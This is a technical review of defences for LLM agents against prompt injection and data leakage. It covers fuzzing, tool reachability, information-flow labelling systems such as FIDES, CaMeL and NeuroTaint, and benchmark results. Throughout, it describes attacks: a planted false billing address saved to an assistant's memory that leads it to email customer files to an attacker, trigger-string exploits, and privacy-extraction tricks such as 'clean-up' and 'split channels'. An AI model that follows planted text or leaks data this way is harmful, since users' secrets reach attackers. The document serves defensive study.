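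4. It revises the most promising requests and tries again, until a harmless test command reaches the call or time runs out.

In one agent, AgentFuzz targeted a search tool that ran part of its input as code, but only if the input contained the text `source_doc`. An ordinary search request would never have triggered the flaw. AgentFuzz identified the condition from the code and added the text to the request.

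Liu and colleagues used AgentFuzz, which runs the agents it tests, on 20 popular agents whose code contained 828 calls to dangerous functions. It reported 34 vulnerabilities, all of them real and exploitable. LLMSmith, an earlier tool that finds paths by static analysis, found 10 of the 34 and gave 332 false alarms on the same agents. AgentFuzz took more computing time, about two hours for each vulnerability found.

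The researchers also checked 83 of the calls that AgentFuzz had not reported. An attacker could not control 78 of them, 4 had effective input checks, and 1 was a vulnerability that AgentFuzz had missed. The vulnerable agent stored the attacker's text during one interaction and did not pass it to the dangerous function until the next. The attack on the office assistant has the same delay, so a test that checks each request separately could miss it too. AgentFuzz models the attacker as a user who types requests to the agent, and it did not test text planted in documents.

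### What the code cannot settle

A static graph contains every path that the code allows, but which one the agent takes depends on the model's output. In the two-agent example by Wang and colleagues, no analysis of the code can determine whether the research agent will search, whether it will hand over its work, or whether the operations agent will send an email, so AgentFlow includes every possibility.

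Changing the model can change the risk without changing the graph. Hofer and colleagues' most effective attack succeeded far more often against Qwen3-4B than against GPT-5, although both models had the same tools. A static analyser would find the same paths in both agents, so it can help a firm decide what to test but cannot replace testing.

The set of tools can also change while the agent runs. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) asked a commercial coding agent to list every tool available to it in one session. Only 43 of the 143 tools (30%) were visible at the start. The agent could load the other 100 with a search tool, so a list made at the start would have missed them.

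However, those first 43 tools already covered all ten classes of effect, partly because one of them was a shell, which can run almost any command. For each class, Takashita worked out what would happen if the firm removed every tool with that effect except the shell.

| Still possible through the shell | No longer possible |
|---|---|
| Write files | Change an outside service |
| Start processes | Publish something |
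| Reach the network | Contact a person |
| Change the code repository | Start another agent |
| Read secrets in the environment | Schedule a future action |

Removing the named tools blocked the five effects on the right only because the shell did not have the credentials they needed. A password in a file that the shell could read might have made some of them possible again.

The inventory covered one agent in one session, and the agent sorted the tools by their descriptions. Santra and colleagues cite research that found mismatches between description and code in 10% to 13% of cases, so some tools may have had effects that the inventory missed. Takashita also left out the permission checks that might have blocked individual calls.

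The result still matters for the office assistant's cut sets, because checking addresses at the email tool is enough only while no other tool can send data out. If the firm later gave the assistant a shell with network access, for example to make spreadsheets, the attacker would have a new path and the address check would no longer be a cut set. The firm would have to repeat the analysis with the shell included.

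Takashita's own checker has a rule that could help with this. A developer writes a map of which dangerous functions each entry point may reach, and the check fails if the code contains a destination that the map does not list. In a trading application with eight planted holes, the checker caught all eight, while the application's existing list of forbidden words caught two. But in a second application, which used two coding features that the checker did not yet handle, it at first found only 3 of the 11 entry points that could reach a dangerous function.

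A firm could apply the same rule to an agent's tools and refuse to load any tool until someone had added it to the graph and rerun the analysis. That would keep the graph up to date, but controlling which of the permitted paths the model takes would still require checks while the agent is running.

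## How does information-flow control stop untrusted data from steering a running agent?

Information-flow control checks an agent's tool calls while the agent runs. The program around the model attaches labels to data and updates them as data mixes. The program blocks any call that fails the check, however persuasive the text that led the model to request it.

### Labels and joins

Dorothy Denning set out the underlying mathematics for ordinary computer systems in 1976. The labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a join, written ⊔. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Anything derived from two pieces of data gets the join of their labels.

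A simple lattice for agents has four labels. Data is either trusted or untrusted, depending on who may have influenced it, and either public or secret, depending on who may read it. In the office assistant, the labels might apply as follows:

| | Public | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | An employee's request | A customer file |
| Untrusted | A supplier's price list | A summary that draws on both the price list and the customer file |

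The summary gets its label from the join:

(untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, secret) = (untrusted, secret)

A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted, and secret if any of its inputs is secret. Joining labels never makes them less restrictive.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) also describes finer labels that list who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text derived from both. For email, a list of readers is more useful than the single label "secret" because the program can compare it with the recipients.

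### The check before each tool call

Costa and colleagues begin with a basic planner, which is the code that decides at each step whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. They add labels to it as follows:

1. The developer's instructions and the user's request start as trusted and public.
2. When a tool returns a result, the program labels it. One label can cover the whole result, or each field can have its own, so that an email's authenticated sender is trusted while its body is not.
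3. The program adds the result to the context, and the context's new label is the join of its old label and the result's label.
4. The model's output inherits the label of the whole context. The program can't tell which parts of the context affected the output, so it assumes that all of them did.
5. Before running a tool call, the program compares the labels of the call and its arguments with a policy for that tool.

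The paper gives two main policies. The policy for consequential actions requires a tool call and all its arguments to be trusted. The confidentiality policy requires every recipient to be an authorised reader of the data in the call. For each tool, a firm can require calls to pass both policies or accept calls that pass either one. If either is enough, the agent can send secret data to a recipient who isn't an authorised reader only when no untrusted data could have influenced the decision.

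In the office assistant's second session, the labels change like this, provided that the store of notes has kept the label from session one:

| New data | Its label | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| The note with the false address | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
| The customer files | Trusted, secret | Untrusted, secret |

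The model's request to send the email is therefore labelled untrusted and secret. It fails both the policy for consequential actions and the confidentiality policy, the latter because the attacker isn't an authorised reader of the customer files. The program blocks the email without judging whether the address is false, so it would also block the email if the supplier really had changed its address.

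### Hiding data from the planning model

Blocking every action that follows untrusted data would make many agents useless. Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to someone as a message. A policy might require the decision to send the message to be trusted, but allow untrusted text in the message itself.

The basic planner reads the emails into the context, and the model summarizes them and requests a call to send the message. By then the context is untrusted, so the program blocks the call even if all three emails are harmless.

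A variable-passing planner stores the emails outside the context and shows the model only a name for them, such as `#read_emails_0`. The model can put that name in a tool call, and the program substitutes the contents when it runs the call. This lets the model forward the emails unchanged. But to summarise them, the model has to open the variable. That makes the context untrusted, so the program again blocks the message.

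The task succeeds if the planner can pass the emails to a separate, isolated model that has no tools:

```
read_emails(number=3)
query_llm(prompt="Summarize ...", input=#read_emails_0)
send_message(to=user, message=#query_llm_0)
```

The isolated model reads the emails and puts its summary in a second variable. The planning model's context contains only the names of the two variables, so it stays trusted and the message passes the check. Text planted in an email can reach the isolated model, but that model cannot call tools.

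Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. FIDES, the full system in the Microsoft paper, adds labels to decide which results to hide from the planning model. It puts a result in a variable only if the result would make the context's label more restrictive, and lets the model see everything else.

### Limiting an answer to one bit

In some tasks the next step depends on untrusted data. A user might ask an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The planning model has to learn whether there is a request, but doesn't need to read the emails.

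In FIDES, the planning model can query the isolated model for an answer that the program restricts to yes or no. The planning model opens only that answer. If the answer is yes, the planning model has the isolated model extract the meeting details into another variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool without opening it.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. Planted text can change a no to a yes, and so cause an unwanted meeting, but it can't give the planning model a new instruction. A choice from k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so four options carry two. Costa and colleagues add the answer's format to its label, with formats ordered by how much they can carry:

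yes or no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

A policy can then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would reject untrusted free text. This deliberately relaxes the policy, because the answer is still untrusted and can do harm depending on the question. If the planning model uses the answer to check whether a manager has approved a payment, a false "yes" could be enough for an attack to succeed.

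The limit also applies to each answer separately, so a planning model with unlimited questions could eventually learn everything in the hidden data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It lets the planning model check yes-or-no facts about hidden data, but caps the number of tool calls to limit how much the model can learn.

### Whether the false address gets through

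The office assistant needs more care than the summary task, because the attacker's data belongs in the recipient field. FIDES would put the note into a variable that the planning model never opens. The model could still request an email with `#note_0` as the recipient and a summary of the invoices as the text. The decision to send an email would be trusted, because it came from the employee's request, but the address would be untrusted.

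The outcome depends on which labels the policy checks. Costa and colleagues point out that a firm can require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the message. Under that policy, the program would block the email.

The main experiments used a looser policy for email. If a message failed the confidentiality check, the program still sent it as long as the call itself was trusted, regardless of the labels on the arguments. That policy would let the false address through. The attacker would have planted no command, and the planning model would have followed a sensible plan without ever seeing the attacker's text. Later work on hazard analysis addresses how to choose a policy for each tool.

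### What FIDES guarantees

The formal guarantee for secret data is called explicit secrecy. Take a fixed sequence of tool calls, and let g be its combined effect on stored data. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of that data whose public parts are the same, written d₁ =ₗ d₂. Explicit secrecy requires that

d₁ =ₗ d₂ implies g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

If the secrets change but the agent makes the same calls, an outsider sees the same public results. The agent therefore can't copy a secret into a public place.

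However, a change in the secrets may also lead the agent to make different calls. Suppose the office assistant reads a customer's file and, if it finds a complaint, emails the supplier to ask for a phone call. The email contains nothing from the file, but a supplier who knows how the assistant works could infer the complaint from receiving the email. This is an implicit flow, in which data influences a result by affecting a choice, without any of the data being copied into the result.

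Non-interference is a stronger property that would also rule out such leaks. If g₁ and g₂ are the sequences of calls the agent makes for each version of the data, non-interference requires g₁(d₁) =ₗ g₂(d₂). According to Costa and colleagues, enforcing it would essentially mean forbidding the agent from taking any publicly visible action after calling a tool that might read a secret. The office assistant could then never email a supplier after opening a customer file. FIDES therefore does not block implicit flows. It also does not block leaks through timing or the size of network messages.

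The guarantee also doesn't cover whether an allowed message is true. An instruction in one of the three emails could cause the isolated model to produce an empty or misleading summary, and the agent would deliver it. In one AgentDojo attack, the planted text makes the agent recommend a particular place to visit. FIDES doesn't stop this, but it marks the text as untrusted so that the user interface can show a warning. A firm could require every part of a message to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't summarise incoming email.

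Information-flow control depends on correct labels, policies and tool descriptions. If nobody marks the shared folder as untrusted, the false address enters as trusted data and passes every check. The FIDES paper assumes that users, system instructions and tool descriptions are trusted, so its threat model excludes an attacker who rewrites a tool's description.

The timing of the check matters too. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, give the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. Before the call, the context contains nothing secret, so a check of the current labels approves the call. By the time the program labels the ledger as secret, the tool has already sent the email. Their system, APPA, instead works out before the call what the label would be afterwards, which requires an accurate description of what the tool reads.

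### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, combining each task with the attacker goals for its environment. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either, although AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES. The researchers reviewed those three by hand and found no policy violation. In some such cases, the benchmark had counted a tool call that the program had blocked.

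The researchers had marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, which makes the result less surprising. A firm doesn't have a list of the places where attackers will put their text. The test shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but it gives little evidence of how often a firm would get them right.

The checks alone stopped the attacks, so the advantage of FIDES is that the agent can still complete more tasks. The table shows average task completion across the four environments without attacks.

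| Planner | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 84% | 84% |
| FIDES, no checks | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES, with checks | 50% | 61% |
| Basic, with checks | 42% | 44% |

With checks on, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner's with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with o1. It still completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent.

The table also separates the performance lost to hiding data from the performance lost to the checks. Hiding data lowered performance by 24 percentage points with GPT-4o, because the model mixed up variable names or failed to use the isolated model when it should have. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the drop was only 6 points. The checks lowered performance by about 11 points with GPT-4o and 17 with o1. A better model can learn to work with hidden data, but the checks still block its forbidden actions.

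Many of the blocked tasks required the agent to do what the policy was meant to prevent. In some banking tasks, for example, the agent had to read a file and follow the instructions inside. In about 43% of the banking and messaging tasks, the right sequence of actions depended on what the tools returned, compared with 5% of the tasks in the email environment and 10% of the travel tasks.

Travel was also the only environment where the basic planner with checks outperformed FIDES, 73% to 41% with GPT-4o. Many travel tasks used tools that the policy allowed even after the agent had read untrusted data, so hiding the data helped little there, and the model still had to work with variables.

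### Tests with newer models

Some of the same researchers later repeated the AgentDojo comparison with GPT-5 in place of the 2024 models GPT-4o and o1. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that the earlier comparison was unfair to labelled agents because it tested an agent that must finish without help against an unrestricted one. Many products ask the user to approve each consequential action, whereas an agent with labels has to ask only when a call fails its policy.

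The agent PRUDENTIA is built on FIDES but tells the model about the labels and policies. Before the model opens a variable, it has to explain why and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which makes that data trusted.

| Agent, with GPT-5 | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
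|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, every consequential call needs approval | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic, with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

FIDES beat the basic planner with labels by about 14 points, similar to the result with o1. PRUDENTIA completed as many tasks without approvals as the basic agent did with a person approving every step. So on this benchmark, a capable model that knows the rules can avoid most of the loss.

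Fewer approvals may also make each one more useful, since people who see constant prompts tend to stop reading them. But an endorsement covers everything in the data. If an agent has to work through ten items in an email, a user who endorses the email once instead of approving ten actions also approves any item an attacker added. In the office assistant example, an employee who endorsed the supplier's document would also mark the false address as trusted.

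These agents also cost more to run. Kolluri and colleagues estimated prices only for GPT-4o, at 0.4 to 1.1 US cents per task for the basic labelled agent, 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES and 3.9 to 6.3 cents for PRUDENTIA.

The AgentDojo runs in this study included no attacks, but Kolluri and colleagues did run attacks on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites. These attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site, and never diverted PRUDENTIA. The user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to base a decision on untrusted text.

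AgentDojo's original attacks are also becoming less useful as a test. Kravchenko and colleagues left the benchmark out because frontier models now resist its standard attack texts without any defence. Resisting those texts doesn't make a model safe, since the automatically generated texts in Hofer and colleagues' study still worked against GPT-5 in the same environments.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested two versions of FIDES on GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. One version only tracked labels and checked calls, while the other also hid data and used an isolated model. In 20 simulated business workflows, attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of runs against the two versions and in no runs against APPA.

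The comparison reflects the policies more than FIDES itself. The team wrote the FIDES policies and left out several rules that the workflows required, such as sending data only to an exact recipient or performing an action only once. The paper's corresponding author also works for Archestra, a company that sells software for securing agents. Still, a firm could easily omit the same rules, and the program would then run harmful calls because the policy allowed them.

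Memory was one such gap, because the policy in the version of FIDES without hiding didn't cover the path from memory to the user. On a second benchmark, the researchers changed the prompt to encourage agents to follow instructions embedded in data, and 103 of 150 attacks on memory succeeded against this version as a result of the gap. No other attacks succeeded against it in that test. With the ordinary prompt, only one attack of any kind succeeded against it in 360 runs.

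### Fixing the plan in advance

FIDES chooses each step as it goes, whereas CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) has a model write the plan as a program before the agent reads any untrusted data. Text in a supplier's document can therefore supply a value for the plan but can't add a step to it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes this as separating control flow (which steps the agent takes) from data flow (the values that pass between the steps).

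Fixing the plan in advance makes an agent less flexible. Kolluri and colleagues explain that a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES can open a variable and accept a more restrictive label. An agent with a fixed plan can't carry out a to-do list that it hadn't read when the plan was made. But a fixed plan has a known length, which limits how many questions the agent can ask about hidden data.

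Kolluri and colleagues regard CaMeL's security as comparable to that of FIDES in scope and guarantees, but they didn't run the two side by side. They cite the original CaMeL and FIDES papers for a reduction of up to 30% in tasks completed on AgentDojo.

A fixed plan wouldn't by itself protect the office assistant. A sensible program for session two would look up the billing address in the notes, summarise the invoices and email the summary to that address. The attacker doesn't need to change any of those steps, so the program would still have to check the address's label before using it.

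*IPIGUARD* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also has the agent plan first, but as a graph. Each node is a tool call, and an edge shows that one call needs another's result. The agent fills in missing arguments as results arrive. It may add calls that only read information, but none that change anything. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded in 0.69% of cases on average, compared with 13.16% without a defence. Under attack, the agent completed 58.77% of user tasks, compared with 54.30% without the defence.

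IPIGuard doesn't label data, so an attacker may still be able to change the arguments of a planned call. To reduce this risk, IPIGuard has the model write a separate call for any instruction it finds in a tool's result. The program only simulates running that call, and the model then fills in the arguments of the planned one. This probably wouldn't help the office assistant, because the supplier's document contains no instruction to separate out.

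Allowing extra read-only calls also carries a risk, because a request that only fetches something can still send data out, as the image request in the EchoLeak attack did. An and colleagues, however, regard a visit to an attacker's website as having no real-world impact.

### Over-tainting

Over-tainting means marking data as influenced by a source when it was not, which blocks harmless actions. Suppose an employee asks the office assistant about a supplier's delivery terms and then, in the same session, asks it to email a colleague about a meeting. The delivery terms are irrelevant to the second request but are still in the context. With a basic planner, the email becomes untrusted and the program blocks it. The agent can do less and less as a session goes on.

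Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested whether a better arrangement of agents could prevent this. They used a simulator with no language model. A typical task had 20 tool calls, some dependent on others, divided among five agents. Certain calls introduced a sensitive label, and every agent kept the most restrictive label it had encountered. The researchers measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

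With four sensitive calls per task, passing all messages through a central agent raised that share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links between the agents that needed to communicate. A hierarchy raised it by 4 points and a ring by 3. In each case, agents that merely passed a message along picked up its label. Other changes reduced the spread:

- Dividing the work among more agents helped, but in densely connected systems the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents.
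- Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents kept the other agents' labels less restrictive.

No arrangement removed the problem, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need safe ways to relax a label. Their measure is only a stand-in for lost usefulness, because no agent tried to complete a real task and a sensitive label doesn't always block a call.

Direct links reduced the spread of labels in this simulation because each message went only to the agent that needed it, but in Niu and colleagues' model of spreading errors, extra links exposed more agents to false claims. A firm that adds links to avoid over-tainting would therefore have to restrict what passes through them.

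The firm could split the office assistant's work between two agents, one for supplier documents and one for email. The email about the meeting would then go through, because the second agent would not have read the delivery terms. The monthly summary would still be a problem, because the second agent needs the supplier's address, which would carry its untrusted label.

APPA instead gives the agent ways to recover after a blocked call. The program can report what would make the call acceptable, such as a person's approval of that exact call. It can also let the agent read untrusted data in a copy of the context that the program later discards. Only a value in a fixed format, such as a number or a choice from a list, returns to the main context.

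With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of the business workflows. Without the branches it completed 56.5%, and without the suggested remedies 35%. No attacks succeeded in any of these configurations, so the branches and remedies affected only how much work the agent could finish. A value in the fixed format can still be false, so the firm still has to decide whether to trust it. Other researchers try to narrow the labels by estimating which parts of the context influenced the model's output.

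### Privacy leaks without prompt injection

An outsider may also obtain secrets through what looks like ordinary collaboration. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, published in September 2026, studied agents that hold sensitive information about one person while dealing with requests from others. They devised three attacks:

- **Shared work:** the outsider asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared page, and the agent writes down the private information.
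- **Clean-up:** the outsider lists true and invented facts about the person and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones, so the remaining entries reveal the truth.
- **Split channels:** the outsider emails the agent asking for a one-word reply, while a shared page asks it to write down the details.

The researchers first tried the attacks on an agent whose prompt contained a strict procedure for checking identity and consent. The procedure was meant to start when the agent received a request for information, but the model often failed to recognise the tasks as requests of that kind. The researchers then tested their own defence, FlowSeal, which checks labels in the program that handles tool calls. Both agents used DeepSeek-V3.2. The table shows the share of sensitive items that leaked.

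| Attack | Procedure in the prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared work | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Clean-up | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Split channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The clean-up attack relies on an implicit flow, because the agent reveals the facts through what it chooses to delete, without writing them down. A system like FIDES would stop it only if its policy treats a deletion on a shared page as sending information. Shim and colleagues didn't test FIDES. They dismiss it because, they say, its language model enforces the policies, but in the FIDES paper the program around the model enforces them.

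FlowSeal relies partly on a model's judgement. Once the agent has read a protected record, its labels would forbid every message to an unknown outsider. To avoid this, a separate model compares the proposed text with the protected records and permits the message if it finds no connection. The formal guarantee therefore does not cover cases where this model is wrong.

The researchers measured how much depends on that model by replacing its decision with a fixed answer. The leak rates are for the shared-work attack.

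| Decision on messages to unknown recipients | Leak rate | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Always block | 1.3% | 0% |
| Separate model decides | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always allow | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The labels alone prevented almost all leaks but left the agent unable to complete any harmless task. This was an extreme case because the simulated data owners ignored every permission request, so blocked messages could never be sent.

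In another test, the owners agreed to share their information whenever the agent asked. Agents with FlowSeal disclosed 32.7% of the items they should have shared, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under four defences that relied on a model's judgement without labels. The main reason was that agents with FlowSeal asked for consent less often, so some legitimate requests failed.

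## What happens to taint when a model paraphrases, decides or remembers?

Giving a model's output the labels of everything in its context is safe, but it leads to over-tainting, as when a supplier's delivery terms blocked the office assistant's email about a meeting. The firm could avoid this by giving each output only the labels of the data that influenced it. But the program would then have to identify that data, and any untrusted data it missed would pass through unmarked.

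In ordinary software, an analyser can read the code to see which inputs affect a result, but no code describes how a language model turns its context into an answer. The model may paraphrase a supplier's sentence until none of its words remain, use it to choose a tool without copying any of it, or save it for a later session.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied calls to language models in programs from 2,103 families of open-source repositories and found that 12% to 14% of the inputs did not visibly reach the output. For those programs, labelling the output with the taint of every input would usually be right. An agent's context probably contains more irrelevant text, since it keeps the results of every earlier step.

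### Hiding what the model does not need

In 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues proposed permissive propagation. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the system identifies the messages that influenced a response, then has the model regenerate the response from those messages alone. The new response needs only their labels, because the model did not receive the other messages.

Finding the right messages takes a lot of computation. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *RTBAS* that the basic method tries different sets of inputs to find the smallest set that gives a similar answer, and the number of sets doubles with each added input. A faster version still needs 16 to 64 extra model calls when the lattice has four to six levels. The method also labels only a single response and has no rule for carrying labels through a series of tool calls.

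Zhong and colleagues' own system, RTBAS, chooses the relevant text before the model acts:

1. The program divides the context into regions, each with its own label.
2. A screener selects the regions that the next action seems to need.
3. The program joins the labels of the selected regions.
4. It hides every region that the joined label does not cover.
5. The model proposes a tool call from the remaining text. If the joined label fails the tool's policy, the program asks the user to approve the call.

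The screener can be a second language model that reads the whole context and lists the relevant regions. Alternatively, a small open model reads the same text, and a classifier judges relevance from the model's attention scores. These scores measure how strongly each output word depends on each part of the input. The classifier was right 81% of the time on test data.

Step 4 limits the harm from the screener's mistakes. If it needlessly selects the delivery terms, the email about the meeting becomes untrusted and the employee has to approve it. If it overlooks the note with the false billing address, the program hides the note and the model has no address to use. Zhong and colleagues therefore argue that mistakes make the agent less useful but not less secure. The screener still reads the hidden text, which can affect what it selects, so a small implicit flow remains.

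On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every targeted attack and reduced task completion under attack by 2%. In the office assistant, a screener that worked correctly would select the false note, because the email needs an address. The program would then ask the employee to approve the email, and the employee might well do so.

Xu and colleagues' tool, Sightline, works out the labels after the model has answered. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, attention is the only operation that moves information between positions in the text. Xu and colleagues proved that a small change to an input can affect the output only if later positions attend to that input. But a model also attends to text that it doesn't use, so Sightline relies on a classifier trained to distinguish the text the model used from the text it only attended to.

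The classifier's threshold can be set for a chosen error rate. At a setting that missed about 1% of true influences, Sightline removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of them and let no attack through the integrity policy.

A missed influence matters more here than in RTBAS, because the model has already read the text and may have acted on it. The 1% rate is also an average over calls like those used to set the threshold, but attackers choose their own text and can look for cases the classifier gets wrong.

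### NeuroTaint: tracing influence after the run

An auditor can also wait until the agent has finished and work backwards from its log. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which looks for three kinds of flow to determine whether an untrusted source influenced a sink.

| Kind of flow | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit content | The source's text or meaning appears in the tool call | A supplier's address appears in the recipient field |
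| Implicit influence | The source changes which tool the agent calls, but its content does not appear in the call | A planted "policy" causes the agent to forward an ordinary customer message |
| Reuse across sessions | The influence passes through memory | A note saved on Monday affects a report written on Thursday |

A flow through memory can also be explicit or implicit, depending on what the agent does with the note.

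Cai and colleagues define implicit influence by comparing two runs. Let Π be the original run and Π′ the run with one source's result replaced by neutral text. The source influenced a later call, to toolⱼ with arguments argsⱼ, if

toolⱼ ∉ Π′ or argsⱼ(Π′) ≠ argsⱼ(Π)

The definition requires that, without the source, the agent would not have made the call or would have made it with different arguments. It also requires that none of the source's content appears in the original call.

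NeuroTaint records the run as a provenance graph. Each node is a tool call, and each edge carries a taint label that identifies the source. When the agent saves a note, NeuroTaint stores the label in the note's metadata, and it writes the whole graph to disk when the session ends. If a later session retrieves the note, NeuroTaint restores the link to the original source. It doesn't report anything until the agent calls a sink.

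It then compares the call with each linked source in four stages:

1. **Marker.** NeuroTaint adds a unique random string to the source's text when the agent first reads it. If that string appears in the call, the agent has copied from the source.
2. **Overlap.** NeuroTaint divides the length of the longest common subsequence of the two texts by the length of the shorter text. A result of at least 0.15 counts as a match.
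3. **Meaning.** A small model turns each text into a vector, and NeuroTaint measures how similar the vectors are. The threshold is usually 0.60, or 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
4. **Fragments.** NeuroTaint splits a long source into groups of sentences and compares each group separately, because one planted sentence has little effect on the vector for a whole page.

If all four stages find nothing, NeuroTaint runs a counterfactual test. It gives another model the original context and a copy with the source replaced by neutral text, such as "No relevant information found". That model predicts whether the agent would still make the same call. If it predicts that the agent would not, NeuroTaint reports an implicit influence.

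### Both sessions of the office assistant

In session one, NeuroTaint labels the supplier document because the document search is a source. It treats saving a note as a memory event, not a sink, so it stores the label with the false address but reports nothing.

In session two, the assistant retrieves the note and calls the email tool, which is a sink. The random marker is probably gone, because the assistant saved only the address. But the recipient field contains the whole false address, so the second stage gives an overlap of 1 and NeuroTaint reports the flow without needing the counterfactual test.

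The firm could use this report to trace the email back to the note and then to the supplier document, but the report would come too late to stop the assistant from sending the email.

NeuroTaint would also report the same flow if the supplier really had changed its address, because it can establish what influenced an action but not what justified it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* draws this distinction and points out that a false memory can cause an action without justifying it.

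The low overlap threshold could cause further false alarms. If NeuroTaint counts characters, a 20-character address needs only three in common with the supplier document, so an address that the employee typed could easily match by chance.

### What TaintBench found

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on their own benchmark, TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks. Half are designed so that untrusted content influences a sink. The agents used GPT-4.1-mini and ran each scenario five times, and a majority vote decided the result.

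NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 (the share of its reports that were correct) and a recall of 0.935 (the share of real flows it found). The baseline, a detector based on FIDES, had a precision of 0.505 and a recall of 0.540. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.928 for NeuroTaint and 0.522 for the baseline.

| Type of scenario | Scenarios | NeuroTaint correct | FIDES baseline correct |
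|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: text copied | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Flow: text reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Flow: influence on the agent's decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flow: across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Flow: other | 28 | 27 | 10 |
| No flow: source and sink both used | 140 | 139 | 46 |
| No flow: source and output on the same topic | 14 | 0 | 5 |
| No flow: output drawn from general knowledge | 6 | 5 | 3 |
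| No flow: clean run | 40 | 40 | 40 |

NeuroTaint missed 13 flows, mostly where the agent had reworded the text several times. It also gave 16 false alarms, including one in every scenario where the source and output merely covered the same topic. Its text comparisons apparently can't distinguish a paraphrase from an independent text on the same subject. This would matter in an office, where many documents and emails are about the same suppliers and invoices.

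The paper says that ablation results confirm the value of the counterfactual test, but it doesn't report results without that test. Instead, it gives NeuroTaint's recall for flows grouped by the evidence needed to find them. For example, NeuroTaint found 37 of the 40 flows that needed the counterfactual test. Those figures don't show how many of the 37 another stage would have caught.

NeuroTaint's recall fell sharply, to 0.547, when the agent's model was changed to Claude Opus 4.6. Many of the "missed" flows may never have happened, because TaintBench labels each scenario by its design and stronger models more often resist the planted text. Recall on this benchmark therefore depends on the agent as well as the detector.

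Cai and colleagues also had a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, review the 203 flows that NeuroTaint reported and decide which actions a security filter should block. It rejected all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 correct reports. Such a reviewer could reduce the false alarms in the office, but it would be no better able to tell whether a supplier's address was genuine.

### Is the comparison with FIDES fair?

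The FIDES baseline had an F1 score of 0.522 on TaintBench and classified 202 of the 400 scenarios correctly, about as many as random guessing would. TaintBench is balanced, so a detector that flagged every scenario would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and a higher F1 score of 0.667.

The baseline's setup seems to be part of the problem. In four frameworks, it reported nothing in any scenario, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. The most likely explanation is that it did not recognise those frameworks' tools. Without those four frameworks, its F1 score would be about 0.58.

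The baseline also seems to differ from the version of FIDES that Costa and colleagues published. Cai and colleagues say that FIDES would miss an attack in which a poisoned search result causes the agent to call a different tool. But in the published algorithm, a tool call inherits the label of the model's context, so a call made after the model reads the poisoned result would fail the policy for consequential actions. The implicit flows that FIDES allows are those that let an outsider infer a secret from the agent's choice of calls.

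Cai and colleagues also say that labels disappear between sessions unless the system saves them. The published algorithm does relabel stored data when a tool writes it, and a tool that later reads the data passes the label on. But a firm would still have to save those labels with the notes. The baseline's 25 misses across sessions and agents may have happened because the implementation left out that step.

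FIDES also has a different purpose, which is to block calls that might be unsafe. It therefore deliberately treats a call as untrusted whenever untrusted data is in the context. TaintBench counts this as a false alarm if the data had no effect. A faithful version of FIDES would probably find more of the flows but still give many false alarms. So NeuroTaint may really give fewer false alarms than FIDES on harmless runs, even if it is no better at finding flows.

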